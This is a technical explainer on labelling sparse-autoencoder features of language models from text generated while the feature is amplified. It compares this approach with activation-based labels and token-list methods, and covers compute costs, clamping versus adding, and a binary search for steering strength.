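# Labelling language-model features from text generated while the feature is amplified

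## What a feature is and how features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, or latent. Many dictionaries have tens of thousands of entries, and some have millions. Training doesn't name the features, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. The usual way is to look at text on which the feature is active. Another way is to amplify the feature while the model writes and ask a second language model what the resulting texts have in common.

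A feature needs a label to be usable. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs for the Qwen3 language models, describes a model that was given an English prompt and began mixing Chinese into its answer. Ranking the features by how active they were on the faulty answer put a Chinese-language feature near the top. This ranking helps an engineer only if they already know which of the many numbered features is the Chinese-language one.

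### The residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that starts as a representation of the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

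Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add a vector too, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. The steering this procedure needs depends on this. The individual numbers in the stream are poor candidates for interpretation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

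Many neurons, the individual units inside a layer, respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which the model uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. If concepts are combinations of neurons, we can look for them as directions in the model's activity, and an SAE is a tool for finding them.

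### Encoder, activation and decoder direction

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the stream's vector **x** at one token and computes an activation for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

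Each feature has its own row of encoder weights. The encoder multiplies that row by **x**, adds a bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative (the ReLU function). If the product is 3.2 and the bias is −1.2, the activation is 2.0. If the product is 1.0 with the same bias, the sum is −0.2, so the activation is zero and the feature is off at that token.

The decoder rebuilds the vector from the activations of all *F* features:

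$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **b** is a vector that is the same at every token. Each **d** is one feature's column of decoder weights, called the feature's decoder direction, and has the same dimension as the residual stream. In the example, an activation of 2.0 adds twice that vector to the reconstruction, and a feature that is off adds nothing.

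Training penalises both the gap between **x** and its reconstruction and the total amount of feature activation. The second penalty keeps most features off most of the time. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% may not belong to any feature.

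### Labels from activating text

The practice of using one language model to label the parts of another goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that most of the 307,200 labels scored poorly and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8 out of 1. Other groups then applied the method to SAE features instead of neurons. Templeton and colleagues applied it to a production model in 2024, and they also set chosen features to artificial values to see how the model's answers changed.

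Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a modern version in enough detail to follow:

1. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded the features' activations.
2. For each feature they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature was active.
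3. They marked the active tokens in each passage and wrote the activation strengths after it.
4. They gave the passages to an explainer, the language model that writes the label (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), and asked for a short description of the common pattern.

One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer gave it an activation-based label: verbs and prepositions of directional movement, often involving a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of the method at $200 for a million features, which largely explains why it is standard.

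A label's quality depends on which passages the explainer reads. When it read only the passages with the highest activations, Paulo and colleagues got concise, specific labels that missed much of the text on which the feature was weakly active. Sampling from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more of that text, but some were too broad to be informative. The difficulty is that features respond to a wider variety of text at weaker activations. For example, the strongest activations of one feature that Templeton and colleagues studied are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but its weaker activations include references to other bridges and tourist sights.

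Labels of this kind can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. The example comes from a paper promoting a rival labelling method, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are. Some users are already cautious about these labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on how AI agents use tools, takes its labels from top-activating passages and treats them as reading aids, without claiming that they are the true names of anything in the model.

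A feature that never fires on the corpus gets no label. In the SAE that Paulo and colleagues used for most of their tests, 15% of features never fired on any of the 10 million tokens. Only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, so the higher figure was largely due to the choice of text.

### What switches a feature on, and what it does

An activation-based label describes which inputs activate a feature, but not how the active feature affects the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation of the original method in 2023, using the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The activating passages would look the same whether the neuron was preparing the model to capitalise the next word or keeping count of sentences.

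The two equations show why the answers can differ. A row of encoder weights determines when the feature is active, and a separate column of decoder weights determines what it adds to the stream. Training fits both so that the sum reproduces the stream, but no term in the training objective concerns the next token. One therefore has to find out by experiment how the added vector affects the later layers.

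Templeton and colleagues treated what activates a feature and how it affects the model's output as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. One of their features activates on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelt variables, division by zero, or a string passed where a function needs a number, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. To test its effect on output, they gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its maximum activation. The model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the bug. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum led the model to describe itself as the bridge.

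In these cases the label from the input side predicted the effect on the output. The bridge feature's label did so even though the feature had been inactive in the text where Templeton and colleagues intervened. This is decent evidence that input-side labels often match a feature's effect on the output. But they chose their opening examples, including the bridge feature, for being easy to interpret, and say that these examples do not represent features in general.

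Introductions to the subject tend to take the match for granted. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how to label a "cats" feature from the examples that activate it, and then how to strengthen it to get more cats in the output. For many features this presumably works. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a reason for doubt. They tested the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2's neurons and found that even the most confident ones were often wrong about the activating inputs, and that the neurons had next to no causal influence on the concepts in their labels. (These were neurons, which are harder to label than SAE features.)

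*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a feature that activates on one concept and promotes another. The feature is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but it promotes the concept of war in the output. Someone would label it "business competition" from the activating passages alone or "war" from its effect alone. Together, the passages and the effect describe a feature that brings in war when the text is about business or social rivalry, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

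Gur-Arieh and colleagues base their output-side descriptions on lists of the tokens that a feature makes more likely, which takes less compute than generating text. They use steered text, which the model writes while the feature is amplified, only to test labels. The war example therefore shows that a feature's input side and output side can differ, but not how an explainer would have described the feature after reading whole continuations. I can only guess at those continuations, but if the feature were amplified on a prompt unrelated to business, the model would probably write about war and make little mention of commerce.

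### The steered-text procedure in outline

A steered-text label is based on what the model writes while the feature is amplified. The explainer reads this text without seeing the passages that activate the feature. The steps below follow feature 20,518 of an invented SAE, whose activation-based label is "words such as 'but' and 'however' in product reviews".

1. Choose a steering strength. The experimenter amplifies the feature, by clamping its activation to a high value or by adding its decoder direction to the residual stream, and looks for a setting that changes the text without wrecking it. With the invented feature, a low setting leaves the continuations looking ordinary and a very high one yields the word "broken" forty times in a row. The experimenter settles on a value in between.
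2. Generate steered text from neutral prompts, which are openings that leave the topic of the continuation open. Given "I think", the model with feature 20,518 amplified continues with a zip that came loose on the first day. Given "Yesterday", it writes about a kettle that arrived cracked.
3. Generate an unsteered baseline, using the same prompts and sampling settings with no intervention. Here "I think" leads to a film, an election and a cousin's wedding. Many of these texts are also chatty and in the first person, so the experimenter knows not to credit those traits to the feature.
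4. Deal with incoherent text. Two of the twenty steered continuations are loops of a single phrase, and the experimenter sets them aside and notes how many there were.
5. Ask the explainer what the steered texts share that the baseline lacks. It answers "complaints about faulty goods".
6. Test the label on new steered text. A judge, which is again a language model, receives the label along with fresh texts from this feature and from others, and has to pick out the texts that fit. If it succeeds well above chance, the experimenter keeps the label and compares it with the activation-based one.

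Feature 20,518 activates on words that mark the point where a review turns, and it promotes the complaint that follows. Seeing this connection requires comparing the feature's two labels.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a procedure close to this outline in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Google's chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default Assistant character and the roles that users assign to it. For each feature, they generated 72 steered texts from 12 prompts, half with the feature amplified and half with it suppressed, and 36 unsteered texts from the same prompts. A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, read all 108 texts, described the most coherent change and marked the texts that showed it. The researchers sorted the steered texts into six groups of 12 by prompt type and steering direction, and kept a feature only if at least two groups each had 10 or more texts showing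 the change. They then checked Qwen's description of each remaining feature and assigned the final label by hand.

One of the features in the study makes the model step out of a role and comment on how someone should play the character. A list of promoted tokens could easily miss this effect. However, the prompts were not neutral, since four addressed the Assistant's identity, four assigned a role and four called for a story. These prompts suited a study of characters, but they tie the labels to those settings, and the same features might look different after a bare opening such as "I think".

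## When generating text is worth its cost

Danilov and colleagues generated dozens of steered texts per feature to find out what it does to a model's output, which takes a lot of compute. Three other methods take less. Two list the tokens that a feature promotes, and the third prompts the model to explain what the feature's direction means. For many features, one of these is enough.

### Lists of promoted tokens

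Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the cheapest method VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection. It borrows the language model's last step, which turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies that step to the feature's decoder direction **d** alone, without running the model on any text:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model performs just before its last step. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token, and multiplying a row by the rescaled direction gives that token's score. Suppose the rescaled direction is (2, −1). If the row for "broken" is (1, −1), its score is 3 and the feature promotes it, while a row of (−1, 1) for "wedding" gives a score of −3, so the feature suppresses it. The explainer writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

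The projection skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means the same thing as it would at the end. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this assumption as the main limitation of this family of techniques. The assumption is safest in late layers. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early layers the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, so a VocabProj label there may only describe what activates it. In late layers, the projection comes closer to the effect of steering.

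TokenChange measures the effect by running the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a public text corpus, and recorded the logits at all 1,024 positions. They then clamped the feature to a high value, ran the same prompts again, and averaged the change for each vocabulary token *t*:

$$\Delta(t)=\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{p=1}^{1024}\left[\ell_p^{\,\text{clamped}}(t)-\ell_p^{\,\text{unsteered}}(t)\right]$$

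Here $\ell_p(t)$ is the logit of token *t* at position *p*. The explainer receives the 20 highest-ranked and 20 lowest-ranked tokens. Since the later layers have processed the change, the list reflects what amplifying the feature does on those prompts.

The two lists can disagree. *Steer-to-Detect (2026)* trained a vector to help separate machine-written from human text and added it at an intermediate layer of Llama 3 8B. The tokens whose logit changes differed most between the two kinds of text included "subsequently", "aforementioned" and "plethora", which suggest formal prose. The vector's alignment with the vocabulary predicted the measured changes poorly. *SV-Detect (2026)* projected vectors with a similar purpose in a smaller model and got fragments such as "astical" and "ermanent", and odd punctuation. *Steerable but Not Decodable (2026)* describes the same mismatch for function vectors,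 which make a model carry out a task. None of these vectors is an SAE feature, but a feature's direction passes through the later layers in the same way, so an unreadable projection is weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

Both methods are still worth using. Their labels usually fit steered text better than activation-based labels did (the section on testing has the figures). The methods also helped Gur-Arieh and colleagues find inputs that activated 576 of 1,850 supposedly dead features, for which Neuronpedia had no activating text.

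### Asking the model what the direction means

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had the model under study explain its own features instead of using a separate explainer. They asked it for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the residual stream at the position of "X" at layer 2 with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a scale, and let the model finish the definition. This method, which they call self-explanation, needs no activating text and no larger model.

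The result depends heavily on the scale. When the scale was too low, the definitions contradicted one another, and when it was too high, the model produced a definition vague enough to fit any word. Kharlapenko and colleagues used two signals to look for a good scale. One was the similarity between the feature's direction and the residual stream at the end of the prompt, which shows whether the model has picked up the direction. The other was the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how uncertain the model is about that token. The entropy often dipped near the best scale and rose as the definitions became generic.

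Researchers generated 32 explanations for each of half the features in one Gemma 2B SAE, at scales from 0 to 200. Llama 70B judged that these agreed with Neuronpedia's activation-based label for about 51% of features, or 54% when the two signals were used to pick the best three explanations. The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements. On a lenient reading, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only Neuronpedia's label in 9. On a strict reading, the counts were 20 and 21. Neuronpedia's labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 wrote them from a few passages per feature.

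The errors follow a pattern. For example, one feature activates on words starting with "Char", but the model defined it sometimes as a gift (charity) and sometimes as something charming. Asking the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it recovered some features of this kind.

A more basic problem is that a self-explanation may not describe how the feature affects the text a model writes, which is what an output-side label should describe. Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted features from layers 6 and 12 at layer 2, in place of a word, so the explanation describes how the model interprets the direction as a word. Steering instead adds the direction at the feature's own layer while the model writes. The comparison with Neuronpedia can't show whether the two agree, because the Neuronpedia labels describe the input side.

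In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write a label from an injected decoder direction, using up to 48,000 pairs of directions and Neuronpedia labels. On a test set of features with well-supported labels, the best version, built on Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, agreed with Neuronpedia 56% of the time. At layer 53 of the same model, agreement was about 25%. Once trained, such a model needs very little compute to label a new feature. But its training targets were activation-based labels, so it learned to guess the input-side label from the decoder direction.

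### What token lists miss

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their token lists can only describe what the vocabulary can express. A token list also records only the feature's effect on the next token. TokenChange averages that effect over 1,024 unrelated positions, which mostly hides a feature that acts only at the start of a reply. Neither method generates text, so neither can capture an effect that builds up as the model reads its own earlier sentences.

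Danilov and colleagues give an idea of how many features this could affect. Their study ended with 529 features across three layers of Gemma-3-4B-IT, which they sorted by what steering did:

- 68 Concept features brought in a subject, such as heavy machinery or teaching. A token list would probably identify most of these, because the subject has its own vocabulary.
- 89 Tone features changed the register, making the text more formal, childlike or gritty.
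- 92 Narrative features made the text more vivid and literary without imposing a theme.
- 15 Assistant-inducing features brought out the model's default character. One replaced the requested role-play or story with a list of further options, and another made role-play characters reassure and comfort the user.

The remaining features mostly affected structure, such as paragraphing and punctuation, or had no consistent effect. The groups can overlap. Danilov and colleagues selected features that distinguish one speaker from another, so tone and narrative features are probably more common here than in a random sample.

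Token lists reveal a style that has its own words. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "progress" and promotes "whilst" and "enquiry", which are recognisably British. Format is harder to identify from a list, because a line break and a dash could come from bullet points, dialogue or verse. A single continuation would show which it is. Stance is harder still, because a response that agrees with the user and one that doubts them can use much the same words.

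### The break-even with a corpus pass

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), needed to label every MLP feature (a single neuron in a feed-forward layer) in Gemma-2 2B. Running the model over 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens to find activating text takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and TokenChange takes 9.9 × 10¹³. The researchers expect all three figures to be roughly ten times higher for SAE features.

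The TokenChange figure of 9.9 × 10¹³ FLOPs looks too low. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 such neurons, and the VocabProj estimate covers one projection for each. But at the rate Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, the TokenChange figure covers only about 8,200 tokens, enough for clamped runs of 1,024 tokens on about eight features. Running TokenChange separately on every neuron would take about 75 times as much compute as the corpus pass, though a shortlist would take little.

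The same arithmetic applies to steered text. The rate is 6*N* FLOPs per token, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model. With *N* = 2 billion, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁰. If each of 72 steered texts is 100 tokens long, one feature costs

$$72 \times 100 \times 1.2\times10^{10} \approx 8.6\times10^{13}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

The corpus pass takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly 450 times as many as generating the steered texts for one feature, so beyond about 450 features, generation takes more compute than the whole corpus pass. The factor of 6 overestimates both figures, because it normally includes the backward pass of training and a forward pass alone takes about 2*N*. It cancels in the comparison, which depends only on the ratio of 3.2 million corpus tokens to 7,200 generated tokens per feature.

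There is a break-even point because one pass over the corpus provides data on every feature. At each token, the encoder computes activations for the whole dictionary, and the same run can supply the residual stream at several layers. Steered text has to be generated separately for each feature, because the experimenter amplifies that feature alone and the resulting text is evidence only about it.

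The number depends on the design. Liu and colleagues report that Neuronpedia's current pass for Gemma-2-2B uses 36,864 sequences of 128 tokens, or 4.72 million tokens. The table compares both corpus sizes with four kinds of output-side evidence, including the short steered texts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to test labels.

| Evidence for one feature | Tokens run per feature | Break-even, 3.2M-token corpus | Break-even, 4.72M-token corpus |
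|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steered texts of 25 tokens | 300 | about 10,700 features | about 15,700 features |
| TokenChange, 32 prompts of 32 tokens | 1,024 | 3,125 features | 4,608 features |
| 20 steered texts of 100 tokens | 2,000 | 1,600 features | about 2,360 features |
| 72 steered texts of 100 tokens | 7,200 | about 440 features | about 660 features |

The main reason to generate text is to show behaviour that unfolds over several sentences. Texts of 25 tokens take less compute than longer ones, but they are seldom long enough to show it.

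Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off on the input side. They fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, instead of scanning a corpus, and ran further scans when a feature needed them. This took an average of 0.59 million tokens for a single feature, 87% fewer than the corpus pass, but 8.8 million for 100 features, 86% more than the corpus pass. Most of the 8.8 million came from follow-up scans for five features. They point out that their scans could in principle serve many features at once, which steered text can't do.

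These FLOP counts leave out some factors that favor using a corpus. A model generates tokens one at a time but can process the tokens of a corpus passage in parallel, so generation takes longer than its FLOP count suggests. Finding a workable steering strength also takes extra runs. For a popular open model, someone has often already published the text that activates its features, so the experimenter doesn't need to run the corpus pass.

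### The explainer's reading

The explainer is usually much larger than the model under study, which affects the comparison more than any choice in the table. With 72 steered texts and 36 unsteered ones, the explainer processes 10,800 tokens per feature. An activation-based label in the style of Paulo and colleagues takes 40 passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, not counting the activation strengths.

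Suppose the explainer in both cases is Llama 3.1 70B, which Paulo and colleagues used. At 6*N* FLOPs per token, reading 10,800 tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, over fifty times as many as generating the steered texts with a 2-billion-parameter model. Including the explainer's reading in both cases lowers the break-even point from about 450 features to nine, or to about 70 with an 8-billion-parameter explainer. The experimenter can reduce this compute by storing the explainer's processing of the unsteered texts, which are the same for every feature, or by showing it fewer texts.

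Steered text becomes more expensive than the alternative at nine features, a low threshold because the alternative is very cheap. Liu and colleagues' own system, an agent that repeatedly tests and revises its labels, used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, roughly seventy times the reading load here. They counted 4,840 for TokenChange. Almost anyone who can run the model can afford a few dozen steered-text labels, but a million would be a poor use of money.

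### Which features to steer

A sensible order is to run VocabProj on the whole dictionary, use TokenChange on a shortlist of up to a few thousand features, and generate steered text for only a few dozen or a few hundred. Danilov and colleagues similarly started with about 69,000 features that were active at the token positions they cared about, and discarded most of them based on their activation patterns before steering any.

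Generating text is most useful for features that someone intends to use for steering, because a wrong label there leads directly to a wrong intervention. It is next most useful for features whose token lists consist of fragments and punctuation, or have no visible connection to the activation-based label. It is also worth doing for features suspected of affecting tone, character or the structure of an answer, even if their token lists look coherent.

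Late-layer features are poor candidates for text generation. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of their 34-layer model because steering there had little effect on the text, and late layers are also where VocabProj is most reliable. Generating text is also of little use when a feature's token lists and activating passages agree. For example, one feature that Liu and colleagues studied activates on construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks", so generating seventy-two continuations would probably add little.

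Generating text only for features whose token lists are hard to interpret can miss effects that a readable list doesn't reveal. For example, a feature that promotes words for the sea may also make the model write in verse. Steering a small random sample of the features that the lists seem to explain would show how often this happens.

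## Amplifying the feature and setting the strength

To amplify a feature, an experimenter has to choose how to raise it, at which tokens, and by how much. Strength is the hardest choice because the range between no visible effect and broken text can be narrow, and where that range falls varies by feature and model.

### Clamping, adding and multiplying

To clamp a feature, the experimenter runs the encoder on the residual stream **x**, replaces the activation of feature *i* with a chosen value *m*, and decodes the result. The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so a careful implementation also computes what the SAE failed to reconstruct, **x** − **x̂**, and adds it back:

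$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\,f_i = m} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

The two reconstructions differ only in the term for feature *i*, so everything else cancels:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(m - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) and *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited reconstruction. The formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) passes only the edited reconstruction to the later layers, so the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. An ordinary unsteered baseline doesn't have this loss, so the explainer could mistake the resulting effects for the feature's.

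A simpler option is to add a multiple of the decoder direction without running the encoder at all:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Another method is to multiply the existing activation by a constant *c*, which changes the stream by (*c* − 1) *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests this for future work, because adding a constant can put the model in states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. The table shows what each method adds to the stream at two tokens.

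| Intervention | Feature silent (activation 0) | Feature active at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 8 | 8**d** | 6**d**, for a total of 8 |
| Add 8**d** | 8**d** | 8**d**, for a total of 10 |
| Multiply by 4 | nothing | 6**d**, for a total of 8 |

Almost all features are inactive on a neutral prompt, so clamping a feature to a value has the same effect as adding that value, and multiplying its activation has no effect. Multiplying would require prompts that already activate the feature, and those would not be neutral.

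Clamping and adding can produce different activations later in the text. For example, once the steered model has begun a product review and written "but", the invented feature 20,518 would activate even without the intervention. Adding increases this activation further, while clamping holds the total at *m*. Clamping is therefore the better default for long continuations.

### Which tokens to steer

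Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp the feature at every token position, and Danilov and colleagues add the decoder direction at every position. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, steer only the generated tokens. Paulo and colleagues start at the final token of the prompt. The model picks its first new token from the residual stream at that position, so steering only the generated tokens leaves the choice of that first token unsteered.

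Steering the prompt also changes how the model processes what it was asked. Anthropic's researchers steered the user's question along with the answer in their 2024 experiments, and listed this as a possible source of unintended effects. They thought steering only the answer might give cleaner results.

For labelling, though, a feature's effect on the prompt may be part of what it does. Danilov and colleagues steered four features that make the model step out of its role, in longer conversations where it had already replied in character. Three of the four still brought back the Assistant, but only when the steering covered at least part of a new user turn. Someone who steered only the generated tokens would have missed this effect and given those three features a wrong label, or none.

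When the prompt is as short as "I think", there is little of it to distort, so it is reasonable to steer every position except the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Paulo and colleagues ignored activations at that token because the SAEs they used had not been trained on that position, and it makes sense not to steer there either.

### Negative strengths

An SAE activation is never below zero, so a negative clamp or a negative α pushes the stream into a state that the feature can't produce by itself. The interpretation of the result depends on whether the feature was already active. In the language-mixing case from *Qwen-Scope*, suppressing the active Chinese-language feature stopped the mixing. On a neutral prompt the feature is usually inactive, so there is nothing to remove, and a negative strength shows the effect of steering in the opposite direction.

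Steering a feature negatively can be informative. Among the 92 features that Danilov and colleagues classed as narrative, 11 made text more literary when amplified and brought out the Assistant's manner when steered negatively. The researchers took this as evidence that the model treats immersed storytelling as the opposite of speaking as the Assistant. But most of the 11 features are almost never active when the model speaks as the Assistant, so "Assistant commentary" would be a poor label for any of them.

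Setting a feature to zero, known as ablation, has no effect if the feature is inactive and often has little effect if it is active. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues rarely saw any change from ablating a single feature, even when they knew that the feature was tied to a behaviour. They suggest that other features carry the same information, and that the model can recover it from other tokens.

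Gur-Arieh and colleagues put texts from positive and negative clamps into the same set when they tested labels. When writing a label, it is safer to use only the positive texts and note separately what the negative ones show.

### Why one coefficient does not suit every feature

Most SAEs have decoder directions of length 1, so adding α**d** adds a vector of length α. The size of its effect depends on the length of the residual stream vector, which varies between models, layers and tokens.

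Suppose the stream at some token has length 1,577 and the experimenter adds a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is

$$\sqrt{1577^2 + 1000^2} \approx 1867,$$

which is 1.18 times the old one. If the stream's length is 840, the same vector gives

$$\sqrt{840^2 + 1000^2} \approx 1306,$$

or 1.55 times the old length.

In most current models, each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. This removes the increase in length but also shrinks the original content. The original content keeps 84% of its former size in the longer stream (1,577 divided by 1,867) and only 64% in the shorter one. The same coefficient could therefore have a small effect on one model and overwhelm the prompt in another.

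Features in the same layer also differ in how strongly they normally activate. Danilov and colleagues measured two features in layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B-IT that both help put the model into storytelling. When a user asked for a story, one peaked at about 86 on average and the other at about 331. A coefficient of 100 is therefore more than the first feature's usual peak but less than a third of the second's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feature they consider the pair's counterpart peaked at only 0.35 in the same kind of story, so a coefficient of 100 would be nearly 300 times its usual peak.

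### Four ways to set the strength

**A fixed coefficient** is the simplest way to set the strength. Jedryszek and Crook added each feature's decoder direction with α = 5 in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A judge found that only 57 of 900 outputs from their standard SAE had moved towards the feature's activation-based label. A training penalty on the SAE's weights raised the rate from 6% to 13%. These rates may be low because the labels did not describe what the features do to the output, or because 5 was a bad strength for many of the features. A fixed coefficient gives no way to tell which.

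The strength can be set as **a multiple of the feature's maximum activation**, which takes the feature's scale into account. Templeton and colleagues still used different multiples, three for the code-error feature and ten for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Danilov and colleagues used plus and minus twice the maximum for every feature. They call this a conventional heuristic, chosen to make the effects readable.

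Their control experiment shows how strong that setting is. They drew 50 random directions per layer, scaled them to the peaks of real features, and put them through the same steering and judging. The consistency test used for real features was passed by 36 of the 50 in the early layer, 30 in the middle layer and 20 in the late layer. So at this strength, a consistent change in the text is weak evidence that a direction means anything in particular. The content of the change is better evidence. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect that held across most prompt types, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features.

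Finding a feature's maximum activation also requires running the model over a corpus. The value depends on the corpus, and a feature that never fires on it has no maximum. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* avoids this by multiplying the activation of the prompt's most active feature by a steering factor. This works for any feature but ignores the feature's own scale.

**A fraction of the residual stream's length** corrects for the problem in the worked example. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, raise the activation at each token by α times the length of the stream there:

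$$f_i' = f_i(\mathbf{x}) + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$$

With α = 0.63, the added vector has length 994 in the longer stream and 529 in the shorter one, and both streams become 1.18 times as long. Feldman and colleagues chose this method partly because it makes layers and models easier to compare.

However, it doesn't make features respond equally. Feldman and colleagues scored how steadily the model's activity moved towards a feature's direction as α increased. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the average score was 0.44 at layer 9, 1.71 at layer 20 and 0.92 at layer 31. They note that for low-scoring features, someone would have to check case by case which values of α are suitable.

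**A target KL divergence** sets the strength by its effect on the output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p*(*t*) is the unsteered model's probability for the next token *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the steered model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention as this quantity averaged over a set of prompts. If steering moves the same fraction of every plausible token's probability to tokens that had almost none, a KL of 0.25 means that 22% of the probability has moved, 0.5 means 39%, and 1 means 63%.

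| Method | What it adjusts for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | nothing | nothing |
| Multiple of maximum activation | the feature's normal scale | text that activates the feature |
| Fraction of stream length | differences between tokens, layers and models | the stream's length at each token |
| Target KL | the size of the effect on the next token | a few short runs per feature |

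The target KL is the best of these methods for steered-text labels because it is the only one that measures how the intervention changes the output. The other methods are useful for choosing where to start the search.

### Searching for the clamp value

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used targets of 0.25 and 0.5. For each feature, they reached each target with one positive and one negative clamp value. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features from Gemma-2 2B. The results of their label tests were similar, but more of the generated text was degenerate, so they kept the lower targets.

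Paulo and colleagues describe a binary search for the strength that reaches a given target. The example below uses feature 20,518, ten neutral prompts, a target of 0.5 and invented readings.

1. Run the unsteered model on each prompt and save its probabilities for the next token.
2. Clamp the feature to a modest value, say 10, and run the same prompts again. Compute the KL for each prompt and take the average, which here is 0.06.
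3. Double the clamp value until the average passes the target. At 20 it is 0.25, and at 40 it is 1.3. The right value must be somewhere between 20 and 40.
4. Try the midpoint. At 30 the KL is 0.64, which is too high, so the range narrows to between 20 and 30. At 25 it is 0.42, which is too low.
5. Stop when the KL is within 10% of the target, in this case between 0.45 and 0.55. At 27.5 it is 0.52, so the experimenter uses 27.5.
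6. Repeat for the other targets and for negative values. The run at 20 has already met the target of 0.25.

The search takes little compute. If each prompt is three tokens long, running the prompts at six clamp values and once without steering uses 210 tokens, compared with 2,000 for twenty steered texts of 100 tokens each.

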